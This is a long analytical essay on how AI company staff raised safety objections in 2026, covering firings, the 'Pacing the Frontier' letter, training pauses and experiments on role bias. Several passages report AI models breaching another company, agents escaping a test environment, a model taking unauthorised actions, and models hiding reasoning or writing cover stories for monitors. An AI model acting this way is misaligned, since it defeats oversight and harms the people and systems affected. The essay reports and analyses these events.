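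Calling for slower development cannot have been enough on its own to get someone fired. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July letter on slowing AI down (Fortune, 2026) and kept his job, though a chief scientist is harder to dismiss than a researcher. The best test would be whether OpenAI has also fired people who mishandled similar information but had never criticised the company. Only OpenAI has those records, and Bot Mutiny found no report that anyone outside the company had checked either side's account.

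The three fired OpenAI employees warned that the firings were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but the risk doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. An employee who can't tell which act got three colleagues fired may avoid anything similar, including a legitimate call to an outside evaluator. Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

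### Opinions and confidential findings

Critics who go public do not always lose their jobs. Hubinger and Marks said publicly that their industry might cause human extinction, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described Coxon's supporters as still at Anthropic more than three weeks later. But Hubinger and Marks shared opinions, whereas companies cited the handling of confidential material when they fired Mitchell and the three OpenAI researchers.

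OpenAI had taken a similar position in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on Leike's team. By his account, he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comments, after checking it for sensitive information. The company called this a leak. He had also given board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, but OpenAI denied firing him for raising such concerns. His account closely resembles the one Balesni gave more than two years later.

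Most safety findings are confidential. An engineer at a frontier AI company can probably post that the industry is moving too fast. She takes a much bigger risk if she tells an outside expert that her company's unreleased model failed on eleven of forty requests, though the expert would learn far more from that failure rate than from the post.

Companies have good reason to keep some findings secret, since a detailed account of how to defeat a filter would help criminals as well as evaluators. Under a fair rule, employees would know in advance which outside experts they may consult and what they may share. The three asked OpenAI for such a rule in their letter.

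The dispute over METR may also reflect two ideas of who belongs to the in-group. The three wrote of a wider safety "ecosystem" and saw working closely with outside experts as part of doing their job well. Someone who identifies mainly with OpenAI would see METR as another organisation, and talking to it too freely as disloyal. Hornsey and colleagues found that people disapprove of members who criticise the group in front of outsiders, but the safety researchers may not have seen METR as an outsider. An ordinary disagreement about who may authorise disclosures could also have led to the same firings.

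The three had not distanced themselves from the company either. They wrote that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives, and they ended with a line that staff had posted in support of Altman in 2023, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Leike had also written that he joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for his research. These statements fit Packer's model of dissent out of loyalty, although people have reason to sound loyal when they criticise an employer.

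### Insiders, outsiders and rank

The intergroup sensitivity effect suggests that companies should take criticism from insiders better than criticism from outsiders. These disputes can't test that properly, because all the leading critics were insiders. The Gebru case comes closest, because Gebru, who worked at Google, wrote a paper with Bender, who didn't. Google treated Gebru far more harshly, but it had no power to dismiss Bender, and a Google employee's name made the paper look partly like Google's own view. A company can find an insider's criticism more credible than an outsider's and still respond more harshly because it is more of a threat.

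The public clearly listened to Coxon. Outsiders had warned for years that AI might cause human extinction, but few reached an audience as large as his. His job gave him knowledge that outsiders lacked, and giving up his shares made him easier to believe. The endorsements from Hubinger and Marks don't show whether colleagues gave his views more weight than an outsider's, because both already shared his concern.

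Inside companies, an objector's rank and how hard they are to replace may matter more than belonging to the group. Curi reports that leading researchers have great leverage because so few people can do their work, and that some have had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Executives may listen to these researchers mainly because they fear losing them to a rival. A junior engineer on the release team belongs to the same group but has much less leverage.

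Executives and colleagues have responded differently in public. Dean, Brockman and OpenAI's unnamed research leader defended company decisions, while thousands of Google staff protested and Anthropic researchers endorsed Coxon. Part of the difference comes from their jobs, because an executive speaks for the company and may face a lawsuit, whereas an employee who signs alongside two thousand others risks fairly little.

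Rank doesn't fully explain how people responded to the critics, though. Bengio managed Gebru and supported her, Hubinger and Marks both lead teams, and Achiam had no obvious duty to criticise the "Right to Warn" letter. OpenAI's head of safety was the person who told Korbak that the company no longer trusted him, so his case is weak evidence of product builders driving out safety researchers. Most of the critics, from Gebru to Balesni, worked in safety or ethics, and there is very little public record of what ordinary product engineers thought of them.

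### The disputes that nobody hears about

Disputes become public mostly because they went badly. If a manager agrees to a two-week delay, the engineer has no reason to resign, write an open letter or call a journalist. These five cases therefore can't show how often companies accept objections quietly.

Suppose staff at one company raise 200 safety objections in a year and managers accept 190, while staff at a second company raise 20 and managers accept 10. Each company has rejected ten objections. If one in ten rejected critics goes public, newspapers will report one dispute at each company, even though the first accepted 95% of objections and the second only half.

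Some disputes that go badly also stay hidden. Non-disparagement agreements kept people quiet at OpenAI, and employees elsewhere may fear for their careers. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the American government that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. Very few of those workers were ever the subject of a news story. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the companies largely decide what the public learns about safety incidents. The public record is therefore missing disputes that ended well and disputes that ended badly, and nobody outside the companies knows which are more common.

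Even when a dispute becomes public, its cause may be unclear. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Whether her case counts as punishment for a safety objection depends on whose account one believes.

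AI companies and their staff have accepted colleagues' objections in some documented cases. Curi reports that Brockman cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company went on to support a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California to require independent audits.

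The staff may be claiming too much credit. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but told Axios that the company's policy positions ultimately depend on how quickly its technology is advancing. People close to the companies said executives were also adapting to a political backlash against AI. All of these could have contributed, and the staff's objections may have succeeded partly because they aligned with outside pressure.

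These examples concern politics and regulation. Managers who agree to cancel a donation may still resist delaying a model, because the delay costs money and cancelling the donation saves it. Launches that a company delayed because an employee objected would be better evidence. The hospital software engineer in *It's about power* won a dispute of that kind, but he did not work at a frontier AI company, and outsiders know about his success only because researchers happened to interview him.

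## Why did more than a thousand AI company employees ask for the means to slow AI down?

The signatories feared that AI would soon improve faster than anyone could control, and they thought no company could realistically slow down alone. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is the strongest evidence against the view that people who build AI reject calls to slow down. But they asked only for the means to slow AI down, so their signatures don't show that they would accept a slowdown at their own company.

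### What the signatories asked for

Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast companies develop the most advanced AI. The letter came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve too quickly for people to understand or control it. They argue that society may need to "buy time", but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once.

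They therefore ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control how fast automated AI research advances. They don't describe these tools. One might let inspectors confirm that a rival has stopped a training run, and another might be a treaty. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, points out that the employees also don't say what would trigger a slowdown or who would enforce it.

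The request does not require any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Some signatories want a slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, collects signatories' statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, promised to fight any permanent pause.

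People with such different views could all sign because the request was so limited. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought it was too limited. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapsing was 2–20% or above 90%, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi would also have preferred the word "stop" but thought many people would not have signed a letter that used it. The number of signatories therefore measures support for the mildest version of the idea, and probably far fewer people would have signed a stronger one.

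### Who signed

Huxiu counted 1,134 signatories within about a day. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) puts the total at 1,324 by 2 August. Signatories had to confirm their identity with a work email address or proof of employment, so the list is harder to pad than an ordinary petition. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours. Google did not comment at first, although Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed an international regulator two weeks earlier.

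On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

LinkedIn is a rough guide to a company's headcount. In March 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent a memo to "more than 2,000 employees", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*. If Anthropic still had only 2,000 employees in July, 27% of them had signed. It had probably grown since March, so the true share is likely between a tenth and a quarter.

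Most employees did not sign the letter, even at the company with the most signatures. Some may have disagreed with it, but others may not have seen it in time, or may work in sales and have had no strong opinion. Researchers probably signed at a higher rate than staff overall, though nobody has published a count.

Job titles show that the letter's signers included people who work outside safety. Of the first twenty people listed on its website, six lead general research and work to make models more capable, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines. Four have titles that mention safety, alignment, resilience or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and four are other executives or founders. The remaining six give no title or a vague one, such as "Member of Technical Staff", which could describe work on either safety or capabilities.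 Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 to lead safety research at Anthropic, is listed only as "Anthropic".

These twenty are among the most prominent signatories, so they can't show whether most signatories were capability researchers or safety researchers. Their titles also don't show who organised the letter.

The signatories whose views bear directly on builder identity include Boris Cherny, who predicted that "builder" would replace "software engineer" as a job title, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI. Penington wrote that he used to wish it was easier to find big improvements in training, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder". He had evidently wanted to make models better and had begun to worry that the work was going too well, so builders don't always see faster progress as good news.

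### How it differed from the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading company did so. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, later founded his own AI company.

| | March 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known signatories | Musk, professors and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour | Founders and chief scientists of AI companies |
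| Number | More than 30,000 | 1,324 by 2 August |
| Request | A six-month pause in training | Tools for a possible slowdown |
| Who would have to act first | AI companies | The US government |
| Response from leading companies | None paused | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

AI companies may have listened in 2026 because the messengers were insiders, as the intergroup sensitivity effect would predict, but the request had also changed and AI had advanced by three years. The responses in the last row aren't equivalent either, since endorsing a letter requires far less of a company than pausing for six months. If OpenAI and Anthropic had received the 2023 request from their own staff, they might still have refused.

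### The case against the letter

On the day the letter appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an article in The Wall Street Journal called "The AI Future Is for Everyone". He found it puzzling that so many people who develop AI talk about doom. He saw the real danger in the idea that AI is safe only if a few people control it. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the letter.

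Zuckerberg's objection doesn't quite fit the letter, because its signatories ask for international tools and don't propose giving control of AI to a few companies. But he has reason to worry, because whoever operated a system that could slow down every developer would have a lot of power, and the signatories don't say who that would be.

Supporters of open-weight models raised a related concern. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. On 24 July Microsoft and other companies published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". By early August it had 235 company signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If the weights are open, many researchers can look for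 faults and develop safeguards.

This is also a safety argument that would appeal to many builders. It resembles the view of the open-source deepfake developers, who valued public code partly because anyone could inspect it. Amodei replies that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer withdraw the model or update its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both points are correct, and which matters more depends on the fault. Openness is useful when the fault is a mistake in a filter, because outsiders can help find it, but it is dangerous when a model turns out to be good at designing weapons, because nobody can recall it.

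OpenAI supported both letters, so the two positions don't have to conflict. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter, although it said it had never called for a ban on open-weights models. The signatories were companies, so the letter is better evidence of commercial interests than of what individual engineers believe.

Other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. One commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News noted that the open model Kimi K3 had just reached the top of the rankings and asked whether those companies wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already warned that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep competitors out.

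In September, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be seeking public favour and the chance to set their own safety terms before going public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the same story that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as military uses of AI (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

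Commercial interest could easily explain why the companies endorsed the letter. It is a weaker explanation for why Penington or Gao signed it, though employees who own shares may also gain from rules that favour their employer. A company that only wanted to keep competitors out would support rules for others and resist outside checks on itself. OpenAI resisted some audits but later backed the California bill that required them, so its record doesn't show whether this was its motive.

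### Four explanations

The most obvious explanation is that they had new evidence. OpenAI's models had just attacked another company, and Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If builders changed their minds because of what their own models did, they behaved much like the Thiokol engineers who saw soot behind the O-rings.

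But the signatories don't mention the breach in their letter, which is about automated AI research. Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause AI on 4 June, long before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the breach. Organisers also needed time to agree on the wording and collect a thousand signatures. So the breach probably persuaded some people to sign but didn't prompt the letter.

The broader evidence of rapid progress seems to have mattered more. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what AI can do, wrote that the recent pace had still shocked him. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, had worked in AI for a decade, and in recent years its progress had surprised her every few months even though she kept revising her predictions. Seeing this progress firsthand had made both of them more cautious.

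A second explanation is that people trusted those giving the warning. Zahn (2026) suggested in *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* that the letter deserved to be taken seriously because its signatories build these systems for a living. An engineer might listen to a warning from her company's chief scientist that she would ignore from a professor.

However, insiders also wrote the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, and only thirteen people signed it. They asked companies to give up some control over what employees say, and no chief executive joined them. viemccoy called the 2026 letter the first of its kind that seemed reasonable, citing its request that the government do something companies couldn't do alone, rather than who made the request.

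This leads to the third explanation, that the request would not cost any one company its lead. Axios compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory in which two sides each have a reason to make a choice that leaves both worse off. Suppose a company gives each outcome a score, where a higher score is better:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races ahead |
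|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The company races ahead | 4 | 1 |

The company scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and score 1, although each would score 3 if both slowed down. An agreement that each side could check would let them choose between both slowing down and both racing, and both would prefer to slow down.

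An engineer who wants her company to win can therefore sign the letter without wanting her team to build less than its rivals. Several signatories reasoned this way. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk, and Gao wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone.

The scores are invented, though, and the companies may exaggerate how trapped they are. A company with a comfortable lead could slow down a little and stay ahead. One that expected a disaster from racing would score racing below 4 and might slow down whatever its rival did. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer without an agreement, so they could evidently tolerate a short pause.

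The fourth explanation is that staff felt they had permission to sign. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Staff who signed were agreeing with their bosses, which takes much less courage than Leike or Kokotajlo showed in 2024. The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, but Anthropic may employ more people who worry about AI.

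Employees didn't need approval from company leaders to sign, since 63 at Meta had done so within a day even though Zuckerberg disagreed. Approval didn't reassure everyone either, and about 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, kept their names off the public list. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid arguments online.

The modest request and the executives' support best explain why so many people signed, while evidence of rapid progress explains why they signed that summer. Loyalty could have encouraged them too, since Packer's model predicts that committed members will dissent when they think the group is harming itself. The signatories could have acted for any of these reasons and still thought of themselves as builders.

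### What happened when companies slowed down

OpenAI had already begun to restrict its research when the letter appeared. Immediately after the breach, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The largest planned run was still on hold.

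The company gave two reasons: the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Signing the July letter had not committed anyone to accept this expense and delay.

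Anthropic had taken a different position a few days earlier, arguing that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic then revealed, around the start of September, that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. In one incident, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

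Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. There is no public information about whether they welcomed the change. Researchers could test the effect of builder identity by asking whether these engineers rate the same safety finding differently after six months on a security team.

Some people credited the letter with the pauses. One signatory, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, asked on X whether the pauses were a "success story" for the letter and hoped companies would act before an incident next time. OpenAI's explanation suggests that the breach and the evidence about Astra mattered more. The letter may have made a pause easier to announce, since many senior staff had just said publicly that the industry might need to slow down.

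OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the August pause. That weekend its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Within another week, Amodei and Altman had both called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI planned to delay going public, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026). Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges had unsettled some start-ups that use the companies' models.

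The US government, which the signatories had asked for help, was not enthusiastic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause," arguing that China wouldn't. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with countries in place of companies. The letter asked for an international effort to deal with this problem, but such an effort depends on a government that thinks an agreement is possible.

OpenAI soon had to pause again. Its agents escaped from a secure test environment over the weekend of 19–20 September, despite the improvements it had made after the breach, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, it later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The second pause covered more of its work than the first, so OpenAI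 had become more willing to stop, at least once something had gone wrong.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" for every company, rather than leaving each to decide for itself. The tools in the letter would have made this possible, but nobody had built them by September.

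### Disagreements between researchers and managers

The Financial Times reported in September that rifts had opened between researchers and managers. By November the disagreement had become more basic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

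The employees' fears came partly from what they had seen in tests. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Monitoring a model's reasoning had been one of the main safeguards, and this behavior made it less useful. One researcher said that once models are smarter than people, they will be able to trick people, and many existing safety methods will stop working.

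Several employees thought executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, and those who knew most about the models feared that executives would put profit first. This is close to the pattern at Thiokol, where the people nearest the evidence were more worried than those who made the decision. It is also the opposite of what a simple theory of builder identity predicts, since the people who make the models asked for the means to slow AI down. The executives deny that they are ignoring the danger. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

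Two dozen people is a small fraction of the companies' staff, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. The sources' jobs are unknown, so some may have been safety researchers, whose work is to look for danger. The report is good evidence of a serious argument, but it can't show which side most engineers were on.

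One proposal in that argument is for the companies to keep their strongest models to themselves and offer outsiders only some of the benefits, for example in science or mathematics. Engineers who love making capable systems might find this easier to accept than an end to training, because they could keep building. But Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

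## Can the effect of identity be told apart from pay, competition and lack of authority?

Existing evidence can only partly separate the effect of identity from the effects of pay, competition and lack of authority. The explanations make different predictions, but at an AI company their causes tend to occur together. An engineer who is proud of building may also own shares, worry about rivals and have a manager who makes the final decision.

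Suppose the engineer who gets a red-team report two days before her release decides to go ahead. Each explanation implies that a different change would have led her to wait:

| Explanation | What would have changed her response | What she privately believes |
|---|---|---|
| Builder identity | Hearing the same finding from someone on her own team | The report is weak |
| Pay | Having less money riding on the release | The report is weak, or it is right but waiting would cost her too much |
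| Competition | A quiet month in which no rival released anything | The fault is real, but falling behind would be worse |
| Lack of authority | Having the power to stop the release | The fault is real |

Her decision looks the same in every row, so an observer would need to know what she privately believes. Even that might not be enough, because people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. An engineer who can't stop a release may gradually persuade herself that it is safe.

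### Bias from an assigned role

People can misread evidence simply because of the side they have to argue. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes experiments in which students played the two sides of a lawsuit. Both sides read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. They were rewarded for accurately guessing how much a judge had awarded after reading the same material ($30,560), yet the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'.

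An earlier version, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), varied when students learned which side they were on. Half knew before they read the file. The others read it, guessed the award and judged what would be fair before learning their side, according to Autor (2006) in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. By the time they negotiated, all the students had a side and the same money at stake, but those who had known their side while reading were less likely to settle. Knowing their side apparently affected how they read the evidence, which is a failure at the step of believing.

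The effect may be small. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role first. They considered the replication a success, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and one of their statistical analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

Professionals show a similar bias, but it is harder to interpret. Spamann (2024) cites evidence that lawyers' predictions about their own cases favour their side, and notes that lawyers partly choose which side to work for. Surveys of AI researchers have the same self-selection problem. The student experiment avoided it by assigning roles at random, so students who played plaintiffs had no more sympathy for motorcyclists beforehand than those who played defendants.

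Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked 139 professional auditors at a Big Four accounting firm to judge five sets of accounts for which the rules gave no clear answer. Auditors who imagined working for the company whose accounts they were checking approved them 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had reason to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the study's consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

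The same researchers then tried to separate the effect of the role from the effect of pay. They had 56 members of the public advise either the buyer or the seller of a company. Each adviser afterwards gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned extra if it was close to the $14 million chosen by a panel of professors. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Advisers on a flat fee were biased too, although they gained nothing by favouring their client. Paying advisers according to the client's profit, or letting the client reward them with future business, made no clear difference to the bias.

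This is weak evidence against pay as the main cause of biased beliefs. The experiment had only about nine advisers for each combination of side and payment, too few to detect a moderate effect. The advisers also stood to earn only a few dollars, while an engineer at a frontier AI company may own shares worth millions.

In a third experiment, Moore and colleagues varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some advisers never met their clients, while others first chatted with them for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. The chat made no clear difference either. Advisers who never met their clients were somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

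Advisers also underestimated their own bias. In the experiment on pay, the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest can compromise professionals without their realising it. If engineers are similar, asking them whether pay or pride affected their judgement won't reveal much.

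These experiments add a fifth explanation to the four in the table, which is the person's current task. An engineer whose job this week is to get a model released may read a red-team report too favourably even if she feels no loyalty to other builders and her pay doesn't depend on the release. A tester whose job is to find faults could be biased in the opposite direction.

However, assigning someone a role such as "plaintiff" also gives them a label, which may create a little group feeling. In the experiments that Tajfel and Turner described, people favoured strangers who shared nothing with them except a randomly assigned label. One way to separate role from identity is to watch what happens when a person changes jobs. A product engineer who joins the red team should start to read reports differently almost at once if role matters most, but later if identity matters most, because she will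 still think of herself as a builder for some time.

Babcock and colleagues reduced the bias in the lawsuit experiment by asking some students to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. One of those 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs who had not made a list. In their earlier research, just telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in the other side but not in themselves.

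### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened in a signed letter to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive within days.

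When OpenAI employees signed a letter demanding Sam Altman's return, they looked like a group defending its leader against outsiders. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire him, later testified that the board had heard Altman and Greg Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But employees also had money at stake, feared that the company would collapse and had not been told clearly why Altman was fired. Any of these could have led them to sign.

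OpenAI staff were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the investors had not yet paid, that the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman, and that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes an employee who said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that staff stood to lose millions of dollars in equity.

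Ilya Sutskever's signature is the strongest evidence that people signed for reasons other than faith in Altman. Sutskever was one of the directors who fired Altman, and had written a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

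Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, also signed. She testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). But she had wanted him back because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a similar reason for supporting his return (Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*).

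The testimony from Sutskever and Murati also limits how much the board's silence can explain, because both knew a good deal about the complaints against Altman and signed anyway. But most other employees knew far less. The executive team threatened to quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the board either (Courthouse News). An employee with no loyalty to Altman could reasonably have refused to accept such a serious decision without evidence.

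Fear of collapse is therefore the best-supported explanation, but it doesn't show whether identity or pay mattered more. People might want a company to survive because they love it, because they own part of it or because they need a salary. Helen Toner, another of the directors who fired Altman, told The TED AI Show in 2024 that all of these were involved. She said some staff were about to make a lot of money, while others loved their team or cared about their work. She also said staff had been wrongly told that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned.

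Toner also said that some employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose him. This fear would have grown as more people signed the letter. Fortune counted more than 500 signatures at one point on Monday, and by the end of the day only 23 employees had not signed, whom Altman could easily identify if he returned. Wccftech relays reports that some staff felt pressured to sign. The order in which people signed would therefore help separate this pressure from other motives, since the first hundred faced less of it than the last hundred.

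The reasons people gave also differed according to whether they were named. Sutskever, Murati and Campbell, testifying under their own names, talked about saving the company, while the employee who talked about millions of dollars was anonymous. One would expect this if money mattered to many people, since few would want to admit it in court, but also if people had different motives.

Better data on who had shares to sell could help separate identity from pay. Suppose 200 of the 770 employees had joined too recently to have any. Even if all 23 people who didn't sign came from this group, 177 of the 200 (88.5%) would have signed without a sale to protect. The sale then couldn't have been the main reason for everyone who signed, though new employees might still have hoped to sell shares later.

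The threat to leave is weak evidence of loyalty because employees risked little by making it. Companies including Microsoft and Salesforce were openly trying to hire them, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). Actually leaving would have been a much greater risk, because Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, Wccftech reports, and their OpenAI shares could have become worthless. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff", according to DailyAI.

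A more basic problem with using the crisis to test how builders respond to safety findings is that the board gave staff no finding to judge. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the firing for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's summary, the review concluded that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner, however, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it impossible to know how well they worked. Even on her account, the staff who signed were not dismissing a test result they had seen.

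### Highly paid researchers who object

Some of the best-paid researchers were among the most outspoken in 2026. If pay made people ignore safety findings, these researchers should have spoken up least, because they had the most to lose. Curi reports that elite researchers clashed with their companies over strategy, and a source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI on policy. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

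This is evidence against the simplest version of the pay explanation, but high pay and a large financial stake are different things. Suppose one researcher has been paid $50 million and could get a similar job at a rival next week. Another has no other offer and will lose $400,000 in shares if she leaves before next year. The second earns far less, but being fired would probably hurt her more. Curi notes that top researchers often have favourable terms for when they receive their shares and considerable freedom to post their opinions on X. A survey of salary alone would miss these differences.

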